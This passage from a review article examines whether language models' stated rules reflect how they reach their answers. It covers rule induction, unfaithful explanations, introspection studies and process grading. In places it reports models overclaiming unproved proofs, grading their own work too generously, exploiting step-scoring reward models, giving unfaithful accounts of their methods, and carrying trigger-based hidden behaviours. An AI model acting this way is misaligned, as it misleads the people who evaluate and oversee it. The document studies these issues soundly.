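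On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and answered the new case correctly 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%. GPT-4o therefore answered at least a quarter of the problems correctly without stating the right rule.

One objection is that answering one case is easier than stating a rule, and a model may sometimes guess the answer. Li and colleagues tested this by changing one example in each problem so that it broke the rule. If guessing accounted for many of the right answers, the bad example should lower scores for answers less than scores for rules. With three examples per problem, GPT-4o's scores fell by about three quarters for both rules (from 50% to 13%) and answers (from 66% to 15%). Claude 3.5's score did fall somewhat less for answers (by 66%) than for rules (by 81%).

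This makes lucky guessing an unlikely explanation, at least for GPT-4o. But the control doesn't address another difference between the two tasks. A stated rule has to be right for every list and every position in it, while one new case tests only one consequence of the rule. If a model infers the wrong rule from the examples, such as "add 7 to the middle number", its stated rule will be wrong, but applying that rule may still give the right answer for the next list.

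The gap between rule and answer scores nearly disappears under some conditions. In a further test on lists, GPT-4o scored 46% on rules and 76% on answers when it replied directly. When Li and colleagues asked it to write out its reasoning first, it scored 50% and 57%, so the gap narrowed mostly because the answers got worse. With five solved problems in the prompt, written reasoning lowered both scores, from 63% to 56% on rules and from 76% to 59% on answers. The gap reversed for GPT-4 on lists of eight numbers, where it stated the rule 46% of the time and gave the right answer 42% of the time. Perhaps a longer list offers more chances to make a mistake while computing the answer.

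Li and colleagues argue that models that answered correctly without the rule did so by adapting a similar example, as in getting [11,11,7] from [10,10,7]. To test this, they varied how close the examples were to the new list. An example was near if each of its numbers was within one of the corresponding number in the new list, and far if every number differed by more than one. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o got 84% right when all the examples were near, 66% when they were random and 49% when all were far.

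They then took problems that a model had answered correctly and tested it on other new cases with the same examples. GPT-4o did best on cases very similar to the one it had already solved, with more than 90% right in one setting, and its accuracy fell as the cases became more distant. If it had been applying the right rule, distance should have made little difference, since the inputs were all single digits and the arithmetic was never hard. This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than the gap between stating the right rule and answering correctly, because it doesn't depend on how well the model can describe what it is doing. Still, 49% accuracy with only distant examples is far above guessing, so the model can't only be imitating near neighbours.

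The results for particular models are out of date. Li and colleagues tested no models from after 2024. They wanted to include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but could not because access was limited.

### Examples that only one rule fits

A model that states an unintended rule hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the examples may fit that rule just as well as the intended one, as the three lists ending in 7 did. Many of o3's unintended rules on ConceptARC also fit the examples equally well. To show that the model made a mistake, a researcher needs identifying examples, like the two parcels that settled which feature the depot used.

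*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) uses items with seven or eight attributes, each of which is low, medium or high, and a rule that sorts the items into two groups. A rule might require the second attribute to be high and the fifth to be low or medium. Other rules require any one of several conditions, or at least a certain number of them. At most three or four attributes matter, and the rest are distractions.

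To check whether a set of examples identifies a single rule, one starts with every rule of the permitted form and eliminates those that put any example in the wrong group. A single example can eliminate many rules. If an item belongs to the group although its third attribute is low, then no rule that requires that attribute to be medium or high can be correct. The examples identify a single rule if all the remaining rules classify every possible item the same way, and so differ only in wording. Liu and colleagues confirmed this for their sets of 100 or 200 examples, partly by exhaustive search and partly by proof.

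Four open models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B) got between 67% and 83% of new items right when they sorted them directly, depending on the model and the type of rule. The rules they stated gave the right answer for only 50% to 63% of the same items, where guessing would give 50%. Depending on the model, the stated rule was wrong on 32% to 39% of the items that the model had sorted correctly.

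No model named exactly the attributes that mattered. The models tended to list too many, averaging between 6.6 and 7.5, which is nearly all the attributes available. This probably explains why so many of the stated rules did no better than chance. A rule that accepts any item meeting one of seven conditions accepts almost everything, so it gets most of the items that should be rejected wrong, and those make up half the test.

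When Liu and colleagues gave the models the true rule, the models did much better on new items. Their earlier errors therefore came mainly from the rules they had stated, rather than from difficulty applying rules, which GPT-4 had shown on MiniSCAN. Asking the models to write out their reasoning or repeatedly revise the rule didn't reliably help.

But the direct answers weren't very good either. The examples contained everything needed to sort all the items perfectly, so a model that had found the rule and could apply it should have scored close to 100%. A score of 75% suggests that the models hadn't found it. The study therefore shows that the models had some useful information about the items, perhaps from their similarity to the examples, but included almost none of it in the rules they stated.

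Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the rule as hints. Naming the relevant attributes helped only with rules that need all the conditions, where recovery of the whole rule ranged from 19% to 84%. Giving both the attributes and their permitted levels raised recovery to between 81% and 100% for rules that need all or any of the conditions, but this shows little because those two hints together are the whole rule. When the researchers added one wrong level to each condition in the hints, recovery fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and rule type. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 100% to 59% on rules that need all the conditions. The examples contradicted these hints, so the models evidently didn't check the rule they wrote against the examples, or didn't check it well.

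Training can remove the gap. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rules that require at least a certain number of conditions to be met, then tested it on new rules of the same type.

| Training | New items sorted correctly | Whole rule recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Rule statements only | 50% | 96% |
| Rule statements and answers | 98% | 97% |

After training on rule statements alone, the model could state the rule almost every time but could no longer sort items better than chance, an extreme reversal of the usual gap. The training may have disrupted the habit of replying with a label rather than any deeper ability, which would make it another task demand. Either way, the model's nearly perfect score for stating rules was no evidence that its answers would be right. Training on both tasks gave good results on both, including on the two types of rule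 that the model had not seen in training (94% and 98% of rules recovered, 97% and 99% of items correct). A language model can therefore learn to state rules and sort items well, although this is not the same as learning to produce one from the other.

A model can also state the right rule without learning it from the examples. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can work out features of a language's grammar from text. Models that recognise the language can recall its grammar, and when the design prevented this, they guessed the features most common among the world's languages. That guess is correct for a language with common features. Tests of rule statements therefore need the same precautions as tests of answers, including some cases where the obvious guess is wrong.

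### Where rules and answers go together

The evidence on the other side is more recent and includes newer models. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built Hero's Journey, a set of text adventures with hidden rules. A player reads accounts of earlier quests and must then defeat a new guardian. In one task, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that will work, and the guardian's role determines the weapon's colour. In others, the rule concerns the steps of the quest, such as whether to perform a ritual before or after buying the weapon. The accounts always contain enough information to work out the rule.

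Since a player could also succeed by trying every weapon, Zheng and colleagues multiplied the success rate by a measure of efficiency:

```
efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)
```

Here n is the number of attempts it would take to try everything, and t is the number the player needed. With n = 10, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.44 and on the tenth 0. The researchers also asked the player to state the rule in words, and another language model graded the answer from 0 to 2. Its grades agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

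The six models included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the rule score and the efficiency score had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would mean the combinations ranked in the same order on both scores. For people it was 0.85, though only seven took part. The correlation was strong for tasks about weapons (0.72) and weak for tasks about steps (0.36, which could be chance).

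This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to. A correlation like this arises mostly because better models are better at both stating the rule and doing the task, and both are easier when the task is easy. The same holds in MIRAGE, where GPT-4o was far ahead of Llama 2 13B on rules (41% against 1%) and on answers (68% against 26%), but each model still scored much lower on rules than on answers. In Hero's Journey, too, some models, most clearly Gemini, had rule scores close to zero but a wide range of efficiency scores. People who missed the rule, by contrast, generally couldn't complete the task efficiently.

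A second experiment comes closer to showing that the models used the rules. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B too few accounts to identify the rule, then just enough, then twice as many. In four of the eight tasks, performance rose until the accounts identified the rule and then levelled off. If the models had only benefited from having more material to imitate, we would expect doubling the accounts to improve performance further. But in another task, performance peaked while there were still too few accounts to identify the rule, then fell. It matched the success rate of picking at random among the weapons already mentioned, so copying is the more likely explanation for that task.

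Having to carry out the quest, rather than only name the right weapon or procedure, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 10 points on weapon tasks and 27 on step tasks. It lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 20 points on weapon tasks but raised it by 11 on step tasks, perhaps because the model could learn from failed attempts.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction*, report an even closer match between rule accuracy and answer accuracy for puzzles with images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, to work out the rule in writing before answering, and compared it with three others. On two collections of puzzles, the models with more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. They conclude that finding the right rule leads to better performance. But this compares averages for four models, so it has the same weakness as the correlation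 in Hero's Journey. Their own results also suggest a more modest role for explicit rules, because most of the improvement did not require worked examples of finding the rule. The original model averaged 49.7% on the puzzles. Training that rewarded only correct answers in the right format raised this to 68.2%, and the full method, which added the worked examples, reached 72.3%.

The order of the tasks may matter. In MIRAGE, the models usually gave the rule and the answer in separate replies, so the answer did not have to follow from the rule. A model that writes the rule first can use it to answer. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) tested how much this helps GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that asking for the rule does little by itself. When an attempt fails on an example, the model tends to patch its answer for that example and stop using the rule.

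Zhu therefore divided the work among separate calls to the same model. One call describes how to read the puzzle, another states the rule, a third turns the rule into a program, and a fourth revises the rule if the program fails on the examples. The calls share no conversation history and pass on only the description, the rule and the current program. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 60.6% this way on a single run, compared with 51.9% when it revised its program directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 54.4% to 62.4%. Each call could still see the original examples, so the model did not have to rely on the rule to find the answer, and Zhu scored the answers rather than the rules. The gains suggest that these models can state rules good enough to work on new cases if something makes them keep to the rule. It is less clear that this always helps. Earlier researchers had found that making models spell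 out their rules can lower their scores on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Zhu's method reversed that effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only reduced it for GPT-5.5.

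## Is a stated rule good evidence of what the model did?

A stated rule is another of the model's outputs. Evaluations based on such explanations can underrate a model that uses a rule it can't state, or overrate one that states a rule it doesn't use.

### Three checks on a stated rule

Researchers can compare a model's stated rule with the examples, with the model's own answers to new inputs, or with whatever caused those answers, and the results can differ. Suppose a model's stated rule is "add the last two numbers", but its answer to [3,4,2] is [11,11,2]. The stated rule is correct and fits the examples, but it doesn't predict the model's answer. The wrong rule "add 7 to the middle number" would have described the model better.

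A model's stated rule can also predict every answer and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Suppose a model sorts whole numbers into two groups after seeing that 27 is a "yes" and 58 is a "no". When a researcher asks how it decides, it replies, "I divide by 9 and answer yes if nothing is left over." It actually adds up the digits and answers yes if the total is a multiple of 9, which always gives the same answer.

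| Number | Remainder after dividing by 9 (stated method) | Total of the digits (actual method) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (example) | 0 | 9 | yes |
| 58 (example) | 4 | 13 | no |
| 738 (new) | 0 | 18 | yes |
| 4,511 (new) | 2 | 11 | no |

The two methods agree on every whole number because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the total of its digits always leave the same remainder. The stated rule therefore fits the examples and predicts the model's answer for any number. But if a researcher changed the total inside the model for 738 from 18 to 17, the answer would switch to "no", although 738 is still divisible by 9. The false account would also mislead anyone who wanted to use the model with base-8 numbers. Twenty-seven is written as 33 in base 8, and those digits add up to 6, so the model would wrongly answer "no". This example is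 invented, but Anthropic found a similar mismatch between how its model Claude adds and Claude's account of how it adds.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer, so the division story is unfaithful. Sherburn and colleagues instead call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide enough range of inputs, and by that definition the division story would be faithful. Most scores for rule statements measure even less, because they compare the statement only with the examples or with the designer's rule. Beger and colleagues went a little further on ConceptARC by checking the model's answers against the rule it had stated, and over 90% of the answers they examined matched.

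### Using a rule without being able to state it

Sherburn and colleagues looked for models that could follow a rule but not state it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on classified strings, including altered ones, until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for each of ten rules. They then asked it 200 times to state the rules in its own words, and it never gave a correct one. A rule different from the intended one would have counted as correct if it described how GPT-3 classified a wide range of strings. After further training on correct explanations of the other rules, GPT-3 still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules and exceeded 15% on only one.

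It is less certain that GPT-3 was using the ten rules. When the researchers left one kind of alteration, a change in formatting, out of the training, GPT-3 correctly sorted more than 90% of the strings altered that way for only three of the ten rules. For the other seven, it may have learned an approximation of the rule, which stopped working when the formatting changed. If so, it failed to state those rules partly because it had not learned them.

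GPT-4 did much better without any fine-tuning. With labelled strings in the prompt, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three rules it followed best, compared with 7% for GPT-3 on its own best three. But the examples were still in the prompt when GPT-4 stated the rule, so it could have inferred the rule from them without having used it to sort strings. Sherburn and colleagues accept that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. Both models date from 2023 or earlier.

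A more recent experiment tested stating a rule separately from predicting one's own behavior. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced every use of five ingredients (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar), and trained the model on the results. The training text never mentioned a ban. When asked afterwards what it would put in a new dish, the model left out all five ingredients about 90% of the time, up from 4% before training. But when asked to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named an average of 0.16 of the five. The untrained model had named 0.48, and those mentions can't have been reports of a ban because it had none.

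The trained model could predict its own behaviour much better than this suggests. Agarwal asked it which of the five ingredients it would use, then checked its answers against the recipe it wrote. The predictions were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. A researcher who asked only for the list would have concluded that the model had almost no access to the rule. Agarwal suggests that the training mainly taught the model to avoid certain words, which would also make it hard for the model to name those words when asked what it avoids. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the training data didn't help.

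### What people learn from an artificial grammar

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in people since Arthur Reber published the first study of "implicit learning" in 1967. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Implicit Learning* describes the early studies. Participants memorised 15 or 20 strings of letters that looked like nonsense but followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules for building strings. Nobody told them about the rules, yet they gradually developed a vague sense of which groups of letters were correct. Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues write in their history of the field, also titled *Implicit Learning*, that participants seemed to become sensitive to the structure without being aware of it. It seems they had learned a grammar they couldn't state.

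*Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) proposed that people had instead learned fragments, mainly which pairs of letters go together. The researchers tested this with ungrammatical strings in which every pair was legal but some pairs were in the wrong place. Someone who knows the grammar should reject these strings, while someone who knows only the pairs will tend to accept them. People judged them extremely badly, though slightly better than chance. Another experiment tested which pairs people could recognise, and their knowledge of pairs appeared to be enough to explain their scores on a standard test of the grammar.

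In a related experiment, reported in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, one group studied only a list of the letter pairs, from which nobody could learn the higher-level rules. This group's results showed the same pattern that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of abstract knowledge. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, also found that people's judgements about isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings.

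So the participants probably failed to state the grammar mostly because they hadn't learned it. They had learned a shortcut, which they could reveal when asked about letter pairs instead of rules. They did slightly better than chance with misplaced pairs, so they may have known a little more than that. A language model that answers well but states no rule could also have learned a shortcut instead of the rule. Before crediting it with a rule it can't put into words, a researcher should also ask it about likely shortcuts.

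### Describing a rule without the examples in view

Researchers can stop a model from inferring the rule afresh by putting the examples in its training data instead of the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names such as "rkadzu". Each training document on this task gave the output for a single input. The researchers then asked the model what each function computes, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. The model could write a correct Python definition for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, and for less familiar ones such as x + 883. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add.

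Treutlein and colleagues also tried a version without names. Each document gave three input-output pairs from one of two functions, chosen at random, without indicating that there were two. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. But they did poorly when asked to pick out the two functions in a multiple-choice test, though better than a model with no relevant training. Perhaps a name helps because the model can attach the rule to it, then retrieve the rule when a question uses the name.

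Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used rules that no one could guess. They invented 100 characters who each choose between two products that differ in five ways. Macbeth, for example, is buying a condo and cares about things like floor area and ceiling height. A random weight w, from −100 to 100, says how much each feature a matters to him, and he picks the option with the higher score:

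```
score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅
```

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then used each model's new choices to work out which weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each feature. The reported and actual weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before the training, the models' reports had almost no correlation with those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

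These reports are informative but rough. A correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for about 29% of the variation in the actual ones. Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75, or 55% of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices might separately teach a model to prefer high ceilings on his behalf and to say that he likes them.

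When a rule applies only under certain conditions, a model's description of it can be scored as correct even if it omits those conditions. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied versions of Qwen3-14B that misbehave or change style only in certain circumstances. One replies in French when the prompt begins with a rare marker. For each version, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make it describe its hidden behaviour. This worked to some extent for all seven behaviours, but the researchers scored the descriptions against sentences such as "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English", which leave out the marker. An earlier kind of adapter, trained on other models, gave almost no correct descriptions in some cases and reported the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

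### Stating a rule without using it

GPT-4o once explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

Mancoridis and colleagues start from how people test each other. A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways and a correct definition rules those ways out. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Formally, let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if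 the only interpretation in F that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself, and if no question in S is unnecessary. A keystone therefore works like a set of identifying examples, with F as the rules under consideration. A language model's interpretation may lie outside F, in which case the model can answer every question in the keystone correctly and still be wrong about other cases.

The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Each model then had to apply the concepts it had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, producing an example that met certain conditions, or editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

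| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate is the share of answers that are wrong. Where guessing would be right half the time, this share is doubled so that 1 means no better than chance. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the results. It halves the figures for all three tasks, although Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the figure for the first.

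The post's other objections are stronger. Students memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people, and the study has no human scores to check this against. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. The failed rhyme is a convincing example, but the psychology questions are less so. They asked models to find biases in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about whether a particular post shows it.

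Mancoridis and colleagues answer the objection that a single definition is too little evidence. When they also required a model to classify several examples correctly, its performance on further examples improved only modestly. They still count every wrong answer as a misunderstanding in their rates, although a model can understand a concept and make a mistake in applying it.

In another test, the researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its output was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. Consistency evidently didn't make DeepSeek-R1 accurate, since it still got 52% of the editing questions wrong, as bad a result as any model's. These models are too old for the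 results to be strong evidence about current ones.

Definitions of haikus and sunk costs are also common in training text, so a model can recall them without working anything out. The study is therefore better evidence about textbook concepts than about the rules of invented puzzles, which have no definition to recall. But when Liu and colleagues trained on rule statements, they found a similar split with invented rules.

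### Identical answers and different rules

A model given the same input twice can also state two different rules. In *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, O'Hare (2026) gave a leading language model a published rule for accepting electronic parts and a company's simulated records showing where the rule was wrong for that company's parts. Across three companies, the model decided 347 of 360 new cases correctly. When O'Hare called the model twice with identical input, it gave the same answers to the test cases both times, but the two rules it stated gave different decisions for 450 possible parts.

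If both calls used the same method, at most one of those rules describes it exactly. But each call could have followed its own stated rule and still given the same answers, because the two rules disagree on only 0.36% of the 124,416 possible parts for a company in this simulation. A test of 60 randomly chosen parts would miss a difference that small about 80% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since the actual test cases were near the border between acceptance and rejection. O'Hare acknowledges that the test was weak and that the finding rests on a single pair of calls.

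Whichever explanation is right, an auditor who filed one of the statements as the model's decision rule would have filed a different rule after asking again. Comparing the statements with the company's records might not help the auditor choose between them. In another small trial by O'Hare, a language model proposed a correction to the published rule. The corrected rule fitted all 30 of a company's records, but over all possible parts it made 2,517 errors, compared with 2,394 for the published rule alone.

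### Do the statement and the answers have the same cause?

If a statement predicts a model's behaviour, that may be because it is true of most models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often they would behave in certain ways in various situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers compared these predictions with what the models did.

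When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The models seem to have had a rough theory of how AI systems behave and little special knowledge of themselves. They also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general.

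These predictions are about general conduct, not rules learned from examples, but the same control is useful for rule statements. "Add the last two numbers" predicts the answers of every model that solves the puzzle, so it is weak evidence of what any one of them did. Inputs on which a model makes distinctive errors are more informative, because a statement that predicts those errors is unlikely to be a general description of good answers.

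Training may give models some knowledge specific to themselves. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that they did so better than other models trained on the same data. Blandfort and Pawar also improved some predictions by training models on records of their own behaviour. But this training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adapter is enough to make a model describe a behaviour it has learned, and that the effect is specific to one domain.

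Even a prediction that is accurate for only one model does not establish the cause. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) addressed this by repeating the experiment with invented characters on Qwen3-32B, whose parameters are public. Partway through training, the model used rules that it could hardly describe. Its choices already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

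To find out whether the later reports had the same cause as the choices, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other from the later version. All 64 made good choices, but only those built on the later version reported their weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added parameters contributed to the choices and to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. A similarity of 1 would mean the patterns were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

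They also tested the link by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the training's effect on the other task came back. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that, in the accurate reporters as a group, reports and choices depended on some of the same parts.

The method can't yet certify a particular model, because the similarity scores of the two groups overlap. Some models that reported accurately had low scores, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model could be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its reports are right but come from a separate mechanism. Like the model that claims to divide by 9, it would pass any test that only compared its statements with its answers.

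## Does grading the reasoning steps settle the matter?

Process-based evaluation scores how a model reached its answer, for example by grading its written reasoning step by step. A grader who finds every step correct still doesn't know whether those steps led to the answer. The reasoning that many current models write before they answer does look like better evidence than a stated rule, because it could have affected the answer.

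### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose a problem asks for the change from £20 after someone buys four tickets at £3 each and a programme for £6. The right answer is £2, and a model reaches it like this:

| Written step | Label based on the final answer | Label based on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 3 = 14 | correct | incorrect |
| 14 + 6 = 18 | correct | incorrect |
| 20 − 18 = 2 | correct | incorrect |

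A solution can reach the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel, such as one in the first line that adds £2 and a later one that subtracts it. Outcome grading gives this solution full marks because it checks only the final answer, while step grading marks the first line as wrong. Outcome grading would reveal the fault only on another problem where the mistakes don't cancel.

The labels follow *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). Its outcome labels mark every step correct if the final answer is right. Its step labels record whether everything so far is correct, so the last subtraction counts as incorrect even though 20 − 18 is 2. To produce the step labels, people compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data, mostly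 because of disagreements or ambiguous problems, and kept 9,856 step labels.

They used both kinds of label to train reward models, which score another model's work. On grade-school word problems, a model trained on human-written solutions got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, and one trained on final answers alone got 23.5% wrong. But among problems with a correct final answer, models trained directly on final answers made a reasoning mistake at least 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

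The lowest rate was 3.4%, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work. This estimate is rough, since it would be 0% if both graders had to agree on a mistake and 6.8% if one was enough. The system with this rate had learned from human-written solutions, but its reward model had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that the predictions of such reward models matched the human step labels more closely than the outcome labels used to train them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar effect. It rewards a model for correctly judging whether a whole solution succeeds, which can also improve the model's judgement of individual steps without human step labels.

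Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems. Their step-scoring model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Three steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 give a score of 0.94, but if the middle one drops to 0.05, the score falls to about 0.05. When the model chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained only on whether final answers were correct.

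All of these percentages count final answers, so they don't directly measure how often the chosen solutions had sound steps. The people who labelled the steps mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers, because those were more useful for training the scorer. They were therefore less likely to see a solution like the one about the tickets.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained to get high scores from a step-scoring model can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that existing scorers usually fail on math problems harder than those in the two standard sets, GSM8K and MATH.

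A mistaken step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, either. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), models that reason at length made more logical errors than ordinary models on one broad test of knowledge (51.1% against 41.4%), but recovered from them much more often. A grader who stops at the first mistake would penalise these models for errors they later corrected, while one who reads on has to distinguish mistakes the model corrected from those cancelled by another mistake.

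### Right answers without proofs

In early 2025, leading models did about as well as top human competitors in mathematics contests that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Four experts with olympiad experience marked the solutions, two working independently on each, and gave scores out of 7 with partial credit for real progress.

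The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3. Seven of the eleven models scored 2.0 or less and together produced only one perfect solution in 168 attempts. Yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

One common fault was to notice a pattern in small cases and assert that it always holds. This can produce the right numerical answer, which earns credit in a contest that marks only answers. Marking only answers can also underrate a model. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, then gave only 2 as its final answer.

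Expert marking is slow, but cheaper marking by language models was inaccurate. o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came closer to the experts' marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models.

These scores are now out of date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that a version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt. For the strongest models, the gap between giving correct answers and writing correct proofs has largely closed at olympiad level.

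### What a machine-checked proof settles

A program can check a proof if the author writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A very small example is the proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

```
theorem keep_first (A B : Prop) : A → (B → A) := by
  intro a    -- assume A
  intro b    -- assume B
  exact a    -- A holds, by the first assumption
```

Lean confirms that each line follows from what comes before. Once it accepts the proof, the theorem holds for every A and B, which no number of test cases could guarantee. Petrov and colleagues point out that the check can be too strict for grading, because a small slip makes Lean reject an argument that is mostly right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that some researchers now use formal tools instead of human labels to train models that judge steps.

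However, Lean checks only the finished proof. It would accept these lines whether the model worked them out, recalled them from its training text or generated thousands of attempts until one passed. Lean's check is enough to establish that the theorem is true, but not to predict how the model will do on the next theorem, since recall and reasoning succeed on different problems.

A proof cannot identify the rule behind a set of examples either. Lean could confirm that B + C fits the three lists ending in 7, but it could also confirm that B + 7 fits them.

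### Do the steps produce the answer?

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, a group that includes Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, tested whether written steps have to make sense to be useful. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, a model had to write out the steps of A*, a standard search method. A* gives each square it discovers a score:

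f = g + h

A* scores each square as g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of rows plus columns between the square and the goal. A square four moves from the start, with three columns and two rows to go, scores 4 + 5 = 9. A* always explores the square with the lowest score next. Because the method is exact, a program can replay a model's written steps and detect any that are invalid, such as exploring a wall.

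The researchers then made a second set of training data by swapping the steps between mazes. Each example still had the right path for its own maze, but its steps came from a search of a different maze. Each model trained on 500,000 examples.

| Training mazes | Steps in the training data | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Valid steps among correct paths | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
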